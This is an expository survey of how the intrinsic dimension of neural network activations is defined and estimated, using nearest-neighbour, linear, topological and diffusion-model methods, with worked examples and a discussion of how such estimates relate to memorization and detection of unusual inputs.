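# Intrinsic dimension of neural network representations as a signal of memorization and novelty

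## What intrinsic dimension measures in a neural network

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally. It can be far smaller than the ambient dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to write the points down. For example, it takes three coordinates to locate a point on a curled sheet of paper in a room, but the point can move along the sheet in only two independent directions. The sheet has an ambient dimension of three and an intrinsic dimension of two, however tightly it is rolled.

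Mathematicians call such a sheet a manifold, which generalizes smooth curves and surfaces to any number of dimensions. As *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) explains, an analyst knows the ambient dimension but has to infer the intrinsic dimension from a sample.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and together they form a vector, the input's representation at that layer. A layer with 4,096 units therefore represents each input as a point in a space of ambient dimension 4,096, and a thousand images become a cloud of a thousand points. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated that the cloud in one layer of VGG-16, an image classifier,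 has an intrinsic dimension of about 19, although the layer has roughly 100,000 units. For the last hidden layers of a range of classifiers, which had 512 to 4,096 units, their estimates ranged from about 12 to 25.

Language models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate vector for every token at every layer, so researchers must also choose which vector represents the text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) uses the vector of the last token, from which the model predicts its answer, and computes one estimate per layer over a whole dataset of questions. The vectors in these models have the same width at every layer, which makes layers easier to compare than in many image classifiers. The estimates are again small: *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak values of about 19 to 22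 across six language models with vectors of 768 to 2,048 numbers.

### The manifold hypothesis

One explanation for numbers this low is the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data such as photographs lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold, however many values it takes to record them. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call the idea controversial but repeat two arguments for it. First, a photograph has close neighbours that are also photographs, since changing its brightness or contrast a little produces another one. Second, randomly chosen pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture, so pictures must occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

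Their own measurements are consistent with this. An image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, takes 150,528 numbers to store at the resolution they used, but they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the images at 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours the estimate used. They also tested pictures of dogs from an image generator that takes 128 input numbers. They set all but ten of the inputs to zero, so that the pictures could vary in at most ten independent ways, and the estimates settled around ten.

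Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own. A single curve can always be drawn through every point of a finite set, so any such dataset could be called one-dimensional. Intrinsic dimension is a property of the underlying shape that the points came from, and the sample is evidence about that shape.

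A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but real data probably does not. Handwritten 8s, for example, can presumably vary in more ways than handwritten 1s. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed, in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. To test whether the manifolds are separate, they trained one generative model per class and compared them with a single model for all classes, using equal compute. The per-class models produced better images on four of five datasets, as expected if the classes are not connected. They also estimated each class's dimension separately, and the estimates varied widely within every dataset except one of house numbers.

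### Dimension at a single point

If dimension can differ from place to place, it needs a definition that works at a single point. The standard definition uses how quickly the contents of a small ball around that point grow with its radius. Doubling the radius doubles the amount of thread in a ball centred on a thread, quadruples the amount of paper in a ball centred on a sheet of paper, and multiplies the amount of air in a ball by eight. In *d* dimensions, the content of a ball of radius *r* is proportional to *r*^*d*, so doubling the radius multiplies the content by 2^*d*. The dimension can therefore be calculated from the growth. If a ball's contents grow 32-fold when its radius doubles, the region around the point is five-dimensional, because 32 is 2 to the fifth power.

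With data, probability mass takes the place of volume. Write μ(B(*x*, *r*)) for the share of the data distribution that falls within distance *r* of the point *x*. The pointwise dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, trace to a 1982 paper by Lai-Sang Young, is then

*d*(*x*) = lim (*r* → 0) log μ(B(*x*, *r*)) / log *r*

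To see why this gives the right number, suppose that the mass in a ball of radius *r* around *x* is roughly *C* *r*^*d*. Its logarithm is log *C* + *d* log *r*, and dividing by log *r* gives *d* + log *C* / log *r*. The second term goes to zero as the ball shrinks, because log *r* goes to minus infinity. Since *C* reflects the local density and only appears in that term, crowded and sparse parts of a sheet have the same dimension.

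Chelly, Houle and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, illustrate the growth rule with three sets of points in a flat plane. Each set starts with about 120 points in a ball, whose radius then grows by a factor of 1.4. By the rule, the counts should rise to about 168, 235 and 461, which correspond to dimensions of one, two and four. The third set can have a dimension of four in a plane because its points are spaced so that their distances from the centre follow a fourth-power law, and the measure uses only those distances. A high score for a single input therefore describes how the distances to its neighbours bunch up, and there may be no matching set of directions to move in.

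Because this measure is local, it can also be much lower than the number of linear directions the data spans. A rolled-up sheet is two-dimensional, but it extends in three directions, so a method that fits flat planes to it will give a dimension of three. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 linear directions to cover 90% of the variance, while their local estimate of the dimension was about 18.

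No dataset lets anyone take the limit, because a ball smaller than the gap to the nearest neighbour is empty. For language models, the limit would be zero even if it could be taken. Schulte and Rügamer note that a finite vocabulary allows only countably many prompts, and hence countably many representations, and the pointwise dimension of a countable set is exactly zero. Every published figure therefore describes growth over some range of radii, and the choice of range affects the result. Similarly, a rolled sheet of paper is three-dimensional at distances below its thickness, and a ball wide enough to reach the next turn of the roll gains paper faster than it would on a flat sheet. Schulte and Rügamer also argue that the common estimators do not track the true dimension of a network's representations at all, although the patterns they find are consistent from model to model. It seems safest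 to read the small numbers above as descriptions of how near neighbours are arranged, and to treat the manifold as an interpretation.

### Three quantities under one name

Papers use "intrinsic dimension" for at least three different things, and much confusion follows from that.

Ansuini and colleagues, like Joshi and colleagues, report a single intrinsic dimension for a whole dataset at one layer. This value depends on both the layer and the dataset. It is useful for comparing layers or trained models, but not for judging a particular input. Chelly and colleagues add that such global values usually exceed local ones, because describing a whole dataset generally takes more degrees of freedom than describing one of its parts.

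A detector estimates the local intrinsic dimension of a single input from that input's nearest neighbours in a reference set, a stored collection of representations. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies this measure to adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier err. In the paper's toy example, an adversarial point and a normal point each have 50 close neighbours at the same average distance, 0.19, so density does not distinguish them. The estimated dimension, however, is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one. The estimate depends on the reference set, so the same input to the same network can get a different value if the stored examples change.

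The remaining quantity is the dimension of a generative model's manifold, which is the set of outputs the model can produce. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) study this dimension at a given image. They think of it as the number of directions in which the image can change and still be something the model would produce. If images have *D* coordinates and ℓ independent constraints hold near that image, the dimension is *D* − ℓ. The manifold of real data can have a different dimension at the same point, for example when the model allows fewer directions of variation than real images have.

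A network's weights also have an intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which training has to adjust them. This quantity does not describe the network's activations.

### Memorization, unfamiliar inputs and detector scores

Memorization means storing particular training examples or labels instead of learning a pattern that applies to new examples. Researchers' tests for it vary as much as the kinds of intrinsic dimension they measure.

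For classifiers, the cleanest test of memorization is to assign the training labels at random. A network can then fit the labels only by storing them, because there is no pattern to learn. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) found that standard image networks reached zero training error on random labels and did no better than chance on test images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different starting points. As training went on, the networks' predictions came to match almost perfectly on the training images, while their predictions on new images became more confident and differed more from one network to another.

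For image generators, memorization means reproducing a training image. Ross and colleagues include partial copies, in which a model repeats the layout of a training image but varies its colours or textures. They also distinguish two causes. One is overfitting, in which the model manifold has a lower dimension at the image than the real data do. The other is that the data themselves allow little variation. Few pictures correctly match the title of a famous print such as Hokusai's "The Great Wave off Kanagawa", so a model that has learned its task properly will still reproduce the print. Both cases are a problem for a company worried about copyright, but better generalization would fix only the overfitting.

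For language models, the usual test splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the suffix. Most earlier work required an exact match, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). But an exact match can occur without memorization, because some text is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on Wikipedia with OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. The model reproduced 10-token endings from passages outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from passages inside it. The researchers accept verbatim continuation as evidence of memorization only where it exceeds a baseline from comparable unseen text. The same standard should apply to any dimension-based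 test of text.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, while an in-distribution input comes from the same source. For example, a photograph of a shoe is out of distribution for a network trained only on handwritten digits. The distinction depends on where the input comes from, so a misclassified input isn't necessarily out of distribution. Neither is an adversarial input, since an attacker usually starts with an in-distribution image.

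A detector for any of these gives each input a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags, so 50 alarms among 1,000 ordinary inputs make 5%, however many real cases there were. Its true positive rate is the share of real cases that it catches. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is called the AUROC. This equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.2 means that the score still separates the groups, but in the reverse direction. Flipping its sign would give 0.8, which is a fair result only if the sign is chosen before looking at the test results. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, a detector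 can have a good AUROC and still raise too many false alarms at the one threshold in use.

Intrinsic dimension should help identify copies because a generator that has stored a picture can vary it in few ways. It can produce that picture and perhaps a few recoloured versions, so its model manifold should have a low dimension around that picture, and a dimension of zero where it can only repeat the picture exactly. This argument concerns the model manifold and does not carry over to other kinds of memorization. For example, when Ansuini and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, the dataset's dimension in the last hidden layer stayed high.

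The intuition is that an unfamiliar input's neighbours are arranged differently. Ma and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial image lies slightly off the manifold of normal data and has neighbours from several manifolds, which together span more directions than any one of them, so its estimate should rise. An input far from all the stored data could also get a high estimate, because the ball around it stays empty until its radius is large, then takes in a whole cluster within a small further increase. By the growth rule, such sudden filling counts as high dimension. But the definition doesn't guarantee a rise. If the network places an unfamiliar input on a thin strand of stored points, the ball fills slowly and the estimate is low.

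## Estimating dimension from distances between activations

Most published estimates of the dimension of neural representations come from the distances between activation vectors. A researcher runs a set of inputs through the network, saves one vector per input at some layer, measures how far each vector is from its nearest neighbours, and estimates the dimension from those distances with a few lines of code. Choices made in the earlier steps can reverse a result.

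### From inputs to distances

Dimension estimates depend on the choice of inputs. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, a language model with vectors of 4,096 numbers. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages per class, cut each one off after a noun or preposition, and saved that word's vector. The nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When they limited both classes to 25 words with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

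In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the peak dimension of their datasets largely followed text length, which ranged from 8-word sentences to 100-word passages. They therefore drew conclusions only from matched sentences, such as pairs in which one sentence joins its clauses with "and" and the other with "that".

The next step is to choose the layer and the position. In a language model, each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Baroni and colleagues save the last token's residual stream at each layer, because only that token's vector can contain information from the entire text. This gives one table per layer, with a row for each text and a column for each coordinate. A researcher can instead pool the vectors of all the tokens, usually by averaging them. An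 average depends less on the final word, but it is a different representation, so its dimension is not comparable with that of last-token vectors. Image networks require a similar choice. A convolutional layer computes values at every position in a grid, and a researcher can join them all into one long vector or average over the positions. Some researchers also use the dimension itself to pick the layer.

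Duplicates have to be removed before distances are calculated. Identical inputs produce identical vectors, and the formulas below divide by the distance to the nearest neighbour, which is then zero. A single exact copy therefore sends a local estimate to zero or makes the program fail, and a near-copy lowers the estimate. Deleting repeated texts may not be enough, because a language model's embedding layer typically has one fixed vector per token, so any two texts that end in the same token have the same final vector in that layer. A detector needs a similar precaution, because an input that is already in the reference set is its own nearest neighbour.

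The usual distance is Euclidean. The estimators use only ratios of distances, so doubling every distance doesn't change the result. Stretching a single coordinate does, because a coordinate with a much larger spread than the others largely determines which points are neighbours. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is a common alternative. For vectors of length one, it equals half the squared Euclidean distance. Squaring doubles the logarithm of every ratio, which halves the estimated dimension. Rescaling the vectors to length one and then using Euclidean distance is a better way to ignore their lengths, because it avoids this halving.

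Finding the neighbours is then a matter of sorting. Ten thousand vectors have about 50 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle.

### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned the growth rule for balls into an estimator by treating the neighbours of a point as the outcome of a random process. Suppose that the data are evenly dense within a small distance *R* of the point. Sample points then land in that region like raindrops on a pavement, independently and at the same average rate everywhere. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. By the growth rule, the expected number of neighbours within distance *t* is *c* *t*^*d*, where the constant *c* reflects the local density. As the ball grows, new neighbours turn up at the rate

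*λ*(*t*) = *c* *d* *t*^(*d* − 1)

Maximum likelihood means choosing the values of *c* and *d* that make the observed distances most probable. If *N* neighbours lie within *R*, at distances *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the log-likelihood is the sum of the log-rates at those distances minus the expected total:

*L* = Σ log *λ*(*r*ⱼ) − *c* *R*^*d*

Setting the derivative with respect to *c* to zero gives *c* *R*^*d* = *N*, so the expected count must equal the observed one. Setting the derivative with respect to *d* to zero gives *N*/*d* + Σ log *r*ⱼ − *c* *R*^*d* log *R* = 0. Substituting *N* for *c* *R*^*d* leaves

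1/*d* = (1/*N*) Σ log(*R*/*r*ⱼ)

The constant *c* has dropped out, so the estimate does not depend on how crowded the region is, as long as it is evenly crowded. In practice it is easier to fix the number of neighbours, *k*, than the radius. The distance to the *k*th neighbour then takes the place of *R*. Its own logarithm is zero, so *k* − 1 terms remain:

*d* = (*k* − 1) / Σ log(*r*ₖ/*r*ⱼ)

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the neighbours of the point at its centre are almost equally far away. The logarithms of the ratios between their distances are therefore small, which makes the estimate large.

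For example, suppose a point has neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The logarithms of 2.0/1.0, 2.0/1.2 and 2.0/1.5 are 0.693, 0.511 and 0.288. They add up to 1.492, and 3 divided by 1.492 is about 2.0, so the region looks two-dimensional.

Levina and Bickel also show that dividing by *k* − 2 instead of *k* − 1 makes the estimate correct on average when the assumptions hold. This is because the sum of logarithms, multiplied by *d*, follows a gamma distribution, and the average of its inverse is 1/(*k* − 2). The correction lowers the estimate by about 5% with 20 neighbours. In the four-neighbour example above, it lowers the estimate from 2.0 to 1.3, although with so few neighbours the sampling noise is about as large as the dimension.

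A method-of-moments estimator uses the plain ratios instead of their logarithms. The average distance of a random point from the centre of a *d*-dimensional ball of radius one is *m* = *d*/(*d* + 1), so *d* = *m*/(1 − *m*). In the example, the ratios to the farthest neighbour are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, and their average of 0.617 gives a dimension of 1.6. Binnie and colleagues describe IDEA, an estimator of this type that averages the ratios over the whole dataset and then corrects the estimate, which tends to be too low.

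The main setting is the number of neighbours, *k*. Levina and Bickel averaged their estimates over *k* from 10 to 20. They got 2.1 for 1,000 points from a Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) and 3.1 for 481 video frames of a hand turning along a single path. Images of a hand on a single path form a curve, which has dimension 1. Levina and Bickel call 3.1 reasonable because it takes several basic views to represent all the poses, but that counts linear directions, which a local estimate is meant to ignore. Camera noise, or frames too far apart to be true neighbours, seem more likely explanations for the extra dimensions.

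The maximum-likelihood estimator is the natural choice for detectors because it gives a value for a single point. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, chose it for that reason, to score individual answers from Llama 2 models. They used 500 neighbours, a quarter of the 2,000 answers they had per dataset. A neighbourhood that large can still be fairly local because distances vary less in high dimensions. In evenly dense 15-dimensional data, the 500th neighbour is typically only about one and a half times as far away as the nearest. Yin and colleagues also tried a version that repeats the estimate for several neighbourhood sizes, fits a curve to the results, and extrapolates to radius zero.

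### TwoNN and the averaging of local estimates

The density of real data is rarely even across hundreds of neighbours. The TwoNN estimator, introduced by Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, therefore uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point and assumes even density only as far as the second. It starts from the ratio *ρ* = *r*₂/*r*₁, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the distances from a point to its first and second neighbours.

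They derive the distribution of this ratio from two volumes: the ball that reaches to the first neighbour, and the shell between the first neighbour and the second. In a Poisson process both volumes follow the same exponential distribution, independently of each other, so the density cancels when one is divided by the other. There is also a shorter route to the same result. Given the distance to the second neighbour, the first is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius. For the ratio to exceed some number *s*, the first neighbour must lie in a smaller ball with 1/*s* of the radius, which has (1/*s*)^*d* of the volume. Hence

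P(*ρ* > *s*) = *s*^(−*d*)

This is a Pareto distribution, so log *ρ* has mean 1/*d*, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of *d* from *n* points is *n* / Σ log *ρ*.

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.10, 1.25, 1.05, 1.40 and 1.15. The logarithms are 0.0953, 0.2231, 0.0488, 0.3365 and 0.1398, which add up to 0.8435. The estimate is 5/0.8435, or about 5.9. The small-sample correction replaces *n* with *n* − 1 and gives 4/0.8435, or about 4.7. With thousands of points the correction makes no practical difference.

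Facco and colleagues estimate the dimension *d* by fitting a line. If *F*(*ρ*) is the share of points with a ratio of at most *ρ*, the Pareto law implies that −log(1 − *F*(*ρ*)) = *d* log *ρ*. They sort the ratios, plot the left side of this equation against log *ρ*, and take the slope of the best line through the origin. They leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few extreme values can ruin the fit. On a 20-dimensional test set with many outliers, the slope was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without the top tenth. On a Swiss roll, it was 2.01 in both cases.

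An even simpler version appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). Half of the ratios should exceed 2^(1/*d*), so the dimension is log 2 divided by the logarithm of the median ratio. The five ratios above have a median of 1.15, which gives a dimension of 5.0, while the line fit gives 6.8. A paper that reports a "TwoNN estimate" from a small sample should state which version it used.

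TwoNN is also the maximum-likelihood estimator with *k* = 2, as Schulte and Rügamer note. The local estimates, 1/log *ρ*, at the five points are 10.5, 4.5, 20.5, 3.0 and 7.2. Their mean is 9.1, whereas pooling the logarithms gives 5.9. The mean is higher because a point whose two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away has a logarithm close to zero, so its local estimate is very large and raises the mean.

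Levina and Bickel took the ordinary average of the local estimates. In 2005 David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out that this is inconsistent with maximum likelihood. If all the points share one dimension and their neighbourhoods are treated as independent, the log-likelihoods add up, and the maximum-likelihood dimension is the total number of logarithms divided by their sum. This equals the harmonic mean of the local estimates, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. With *k* = 2, the ordinary average does not converge as the sample grows, because its expected value is infinite.

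Binnie and colleagues compared the ordinary average with the harmonic mean on 2,500 points from each of two six-dimensional shapes. With few neighbours, the ordinary average was far from the true dimension and the harmonic mean was much closer. The harmonic mean is not better for every estimator, since one that uses angles did better with the ordinary average. When the data vary in dimension, the harmonic mean also gives more weight to the lower values. If half of a dataset is 5-dimensional and half is 20-dimensional, the harmonic mean is 8, which describes neither half. A detector avoids this problem because it scores each input separately.

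### Gride and the choice of scale

Small random disturbances affect the distances to the nearest neighbours most. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to neighbours farther out. Its estimator, Gride, compares the distance to the *k*th neighbour with the distance to a nearer one, the *a*th. Researchers usually set *a* to half of *k*, for example comparing the 4th neighbour with the 2nd, or the 64th with the 32nd.

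As before, given the distance to the *k*th neighbour, the *k* − 1 nearer neighbours are spread evenly through the ball of that radius. The share of the ball's volume that lies within the *a*th neighbour's distance is (*r*ₐ/*r*ₖ)^*d*, which follows a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *k* − *a*. Gride numerically finds the value of *d* that makes the observed ratios most probable. With *a* = 1 and *k* = 2, the beta distribution is flat and Gride reduces to TwoNN. The standard maximum-likelihood estimator can also use neighbours out to the 64th, but its sum still includes the nearest and noisiest distances, which Gride leaves out.

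Facco and colleagues also estimate dimension at larger scales by subsampling the data, because nearest neighbours are farther apart in a smaller sample. They tested this on 50,000 points from a plane, with slight noise in 20 other directions. In subsamples of about 1,000 points the estimate settled at 2, the dimension of the plane. In larger subsamples it rose, because the neighbours were so close that the noise counted as extra directions. They take the relevant dimension to be the estimate at a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate hardly changes. Gride allows a search for a plateau without discarding data, so it loses less statistical power.

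Studies of language models now commonly estimate dimension at several scales. Schulte and Rügamer ran Gride on 10,000 prompts at six scales. The smallest scale compares the distances from each activation to its 1st and 2nd neighbours, and the largest compares the distances to its 32nd and 64th. Osman and colleagues also used six scales, with *k* from 16 to 512, and repeated each measurement on four separate samples with the same set of nouns.

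Their results show that the scale can determine what the estimate describes. Passages that end in the same word have similar last-token vectors, so they form a cluster. With 10,000 passages and 100 final nouns, each cluster contains 100 passages. At *k* = 64, the neighbours can all come from one cluster, and the estimate describes how a single noun's vector varies with its context. At *k* = 256, both of the neighbours that Gride compares lie outside the cluster, and the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged. Using fewer nouns raised the estimate in the first case and lowered it in the second. The switch between the two cases began where *k* equalled the number of passages per noun, as the counting argument predicts, although the clusters were less distinct in the last layers.

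This probably explains the reversal between nouns and prepositions, which Osman and colleagues measured at *k* = 128. The original samples averaged about four passages per noun but more than 200 per preposition, so the noun estimate reflected differences between words, while the preposition estimate mostly reflected differences between uses of the same word. With 400 passages per word, both estimates reflected differences between uses of the same word.

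### Linear measures on curved data

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most, and the variance along each. Researchers turn these variances into a dimension in several ways, such as counting the directions needed to cover, say, 90% of the total variance, or computing the participation ratio, which is the square of the variances' sum divided by the sum of their squares. If the cloud varies equally in *D* directions and not at all in the others, the participation ratio is *D*.

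As with the rolled-up sheet, both measures depend on the directions in which a curved surface extends. Points spread evenly around a circle vary equally in two directions, so their participation ratio is 2, although a circle is one-dimensional. Points spread evenly over the surface of a ball, which is two-dimensional, have a participation ratio of 3.

The participation ratio can also be too low. For a three-dimensional cloud with variances of 100, 1 and 1, it is 1.04, because one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. Such differences in spread have little effect on nearest-neighbour estimates. When Levina and Bickel stretched a five-dimensional cloud, their estimate barely fell until the cloud was almost a line. A linear measure and a nearest-neighbour estimate can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The participation ratio is a reasonable summary of how evenly variance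 is spread over directions, and it is stable and takes little compute, but it doesn't count local degrees of freedom.

Local PCA applies PCA to one small neighbourhood at a time, where a curved surface is nearly flat. It needs a rule for which variances are large enough to count, and the estimate depends heavily on that rule. Binnie and colleagues applied eight rules to the same 12-dimensional surface, with 80 neighbours per point, and the estimates ranged from 11.1 to 23.3. Local PCA also can't return a dimension higher than the number of neighbours.

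Binnie and colleagues also tested both kinds of local estimator on 10,000 points from a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a ring. As the neighbourhoods grew, local PCA wrongly gave a dimension of three at more and more points, starting on the inner side of the ring. The maximum-likelihood estimator made fewer such mistakes with larger neighbourhoods. They suggest that curvature directly worsens the fit of a flat plane but only slightly shortens the distances from a point to its neighbours.

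### Persistent homology

Persistent homology studies how the shape of a point cloud changes as a ball around each point grows. The simplest version records the distances at which separate clusters merge, which are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network connecting all the points. The estimator uses the total length of this tree. If *n* points fill a *d*-dimensional region, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*). The tree has *n* − 1 edges, so its total length grows roughly as *n*^(1 − 1/*d*). A researcher computes the length for subsamples of different sizes, plots its logarithm against the logarithm of *n*, and measures the slope *m*. The dimension is 1/(1 − *m*).

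For example, doubling the number of points on a flat sheet multiplies the length of the tree by about 1.41, which means a slope of 0.5 and a dimension of 2. In ten dimensions the factor is 1.87 and in eleven it is 1.88, so the slope has to be measured very accurately. Overestimating the slope by 0.01 raises the estimated dimension from 10 to 11.1, or from 50 to 100.

The method needs no neighbourhood size. A researcher can raise the edge lengths to a power before adding them up, with a matching change to the formula, but the choice of power has little effect. On 1,000 points from an eight-dimensional sphere, powers from 0.5 to 2 gave estimates between 7.5 and 7.7. Because the estimate describes a whole cloud of points, a detector can use it to score a text only if the text has its own cloud, such as the vectors of all its tokens.

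### Choosing an estimator

Binnie and colleagues tested 13 estimators on artificial datasets with 1 to 70 dimensions. TwoNN, Gride and persistent homology needed little tuning and were often accurate on low-dimensional data with 625 or 1,250 points. The maximum-likelihood estimator and local PCA needed 2,500 to 5,000 points for similar accuracy, but their estimates varied less from sample to sample. Expected simplex skewness (ESS) performed best overall. It uses the angles between the directions from a point to its neighbours, which are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. Binnie and colleagues recommend ESS as a standard comparison, though it is rare in work on neural networks.

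No estimator did well on curved data with more than six dimensions. This is a serious limitation for neural representations, because most estimates of their dimension are higher than six and there is little reason to expect the representations to be flat. Binnie and colleagues advise using several estimators with a range of settings, since no single choice works for all data.

The choice of estimator depends partly on the purpose. The maximum-likelihood estimator is the obvious candidate for scoring individual inputs, with a fixed reference set and the same *k* for every input. For comparing layers or datasets, TwoNN is simple, and Gride adds control over the scale. Baroni and colleagues chose TwoNN because it makes few assumptions, agrees closely with other estimators and has been popular in earlier work. Agreement and popularity make results easier to compare but are weak evidence of accuracy,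 because estimators that rely on the same distances can share the same errors. For image generators, another option is an estimator that uses a diffusion model instead of a neighbour search.

Two free Python packages, scikit-dimension and DADApy, cover most of these methods. Scikit-dimension includes the maximum-likelihood estimator, TwoNN, local PCA and ESS, and Binnie and colleagues have published an extended version with Gride and persistent homology. Osman and colleagues ran Gride in DADApy. The default settings are worth checking before use. In scikit-dimension, two of the rules for local PCA have a default threshold of 0.05 but apply it differently. On one six-dimensional test surface, they gave dimension estimates of 11.1 and 5.9.

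## Estimating dimension from a diffusion model

A nearest-neighbour estimate needs a reference set, but for images, a trained diffusion model can replace that set. Diffusion models generate images in systems such as Stable Diffusion. During training, the network learns to predict the Gaussian noise added to images, at levels from barely visible to overwhelming. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

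A network that predicts the noise also provides the score function, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data:

*s*(*x*) = ∇ log *p*(*x*)

The score at a point is a vector that points in the direction where the density of the noisy data increases fastest. The network predicts the noise in units of its standard deviation, *σ*, and the score is that prediction divided by −*σ*.

*Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) shows that near a manifold, at low noise, the score consists of a pull straight back to the manifold plus a bounded remainder. The pull equals the distance to the manifold divided by *σ*², so it dominates when *σ* is small. Moving off the manifold therefore produces a strong pull back, while moving along it changes the score very little. The dimension at an image is the number of directions without a pull. Counting them requires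 no comparison with other images, so the training data affect the estimate only through what the model learned from them.

The learned score describes the model's own distribution, so the estimate is the dimension of the model manifold. It matches the dimension of the real data only if the model has learned the data well. The points are images or compressed codes for images, not hidden-layer activations. To measure a classifier's representations this way, a researcher would first have to train a diffusion model on them.

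### The normal bundle method

"Normal" here means perpendicular to the manifold. For data on a flat sheet in a room, every score vector near the sheet is perpendicular to it. These vectors span one of the room's three dimensions, so the sheet has dimension 3 − 1 = 2.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, apply the same subtraction to images with *D* coordinates. They make 4*D* slightly noisy copies of an image, compute the score at each copy, and put these score vectors into a matrix. A singular value decomposition finds the matrix's independent directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the vectors extend in that direction. The values are large for directions perpendicular to the manifold and close to zero for directions along it. They sort the values, count those before the largest drop,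 and subtract that count from *D*. The method needs many copies because a set of vectors can't span more directions than it has members.

On a 50-dimensional sphere in 100 dimensions, the diffusion-model method estimated 51 dimensions, while the maximum-likelihood estimator gave 34 to 36. On synthetic images with 100 degrees of freedom, the method gave 98, compared with 35 to 40 from the maximum-likelihood estimator. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its estimates ranged from 66 for the 1s to 152 for the 9s, while the maximum-likelihood estimator gave 13 or 14 for the whole dataset. Stanczuk and colleagues conclude that published neighbour-based estimates for image datasets, such as those of Pope and colleagues, are too low.

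They also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a fixed number of values and then rebuild it, to support the estimate. Using more than about 152 values hardly improved the rebuilt digits. This is weak evidence for a dimension of 152, because an autoencoder can need more values than the data have dimensions. A circle, for instance, is one-dimensional but takes two numbers to encode continuously. The tests on shapes of known dimension are more convincing, and another comparison supports the same conclusion. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) used the possible joint angles of robot arms, whose dimension follows from the constraints on the arm. The neighbour-based estimates were correct only for the lower-dimensional cases.

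The normal bundle method has an unreliable cut-off rule and requires a lot of computation. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found that it often returned the ambient dimension, for example 800 for 200-dimensional data in 800 dimensions. The method places its cut-off at the largest drop between successive singular values. Sometimes a few singular values are far larger than the rest, so this drop comes too early in the list. When they instead looked for a range of cut-offs over which the estimate was stable, they got 207. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) uses the ratio of successive singular values instead of their difference.

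The computing time is harder to fix. Stable Diffusion works on compressed codes of 16,384 numbers, so the method needs 65,536 score vectors per image. Kamkari and colleagues report that computing them takes 2.5 hours, before decomposing the matrix.

### FLIPD

Kamkari and colleagues propose FLIPD, an estimator that needs much less computation and uses the growth rule for balls in a different form. Noise of size *σ* spreads each data point over a volume proportional to *σ*^*D*, dividing its density by that factor. A point on the manifold also receives density from all the data within a distance of about *σ*, an amount that grows as *σ*^*d*. The density of the noisy data at that point is therefore proportional to *σ*^(*d* − *D*). The log-density is linear in log *σ* with slope *d* − *D*, so adding *D* to the slope gives the intrinsic dimension *d*.

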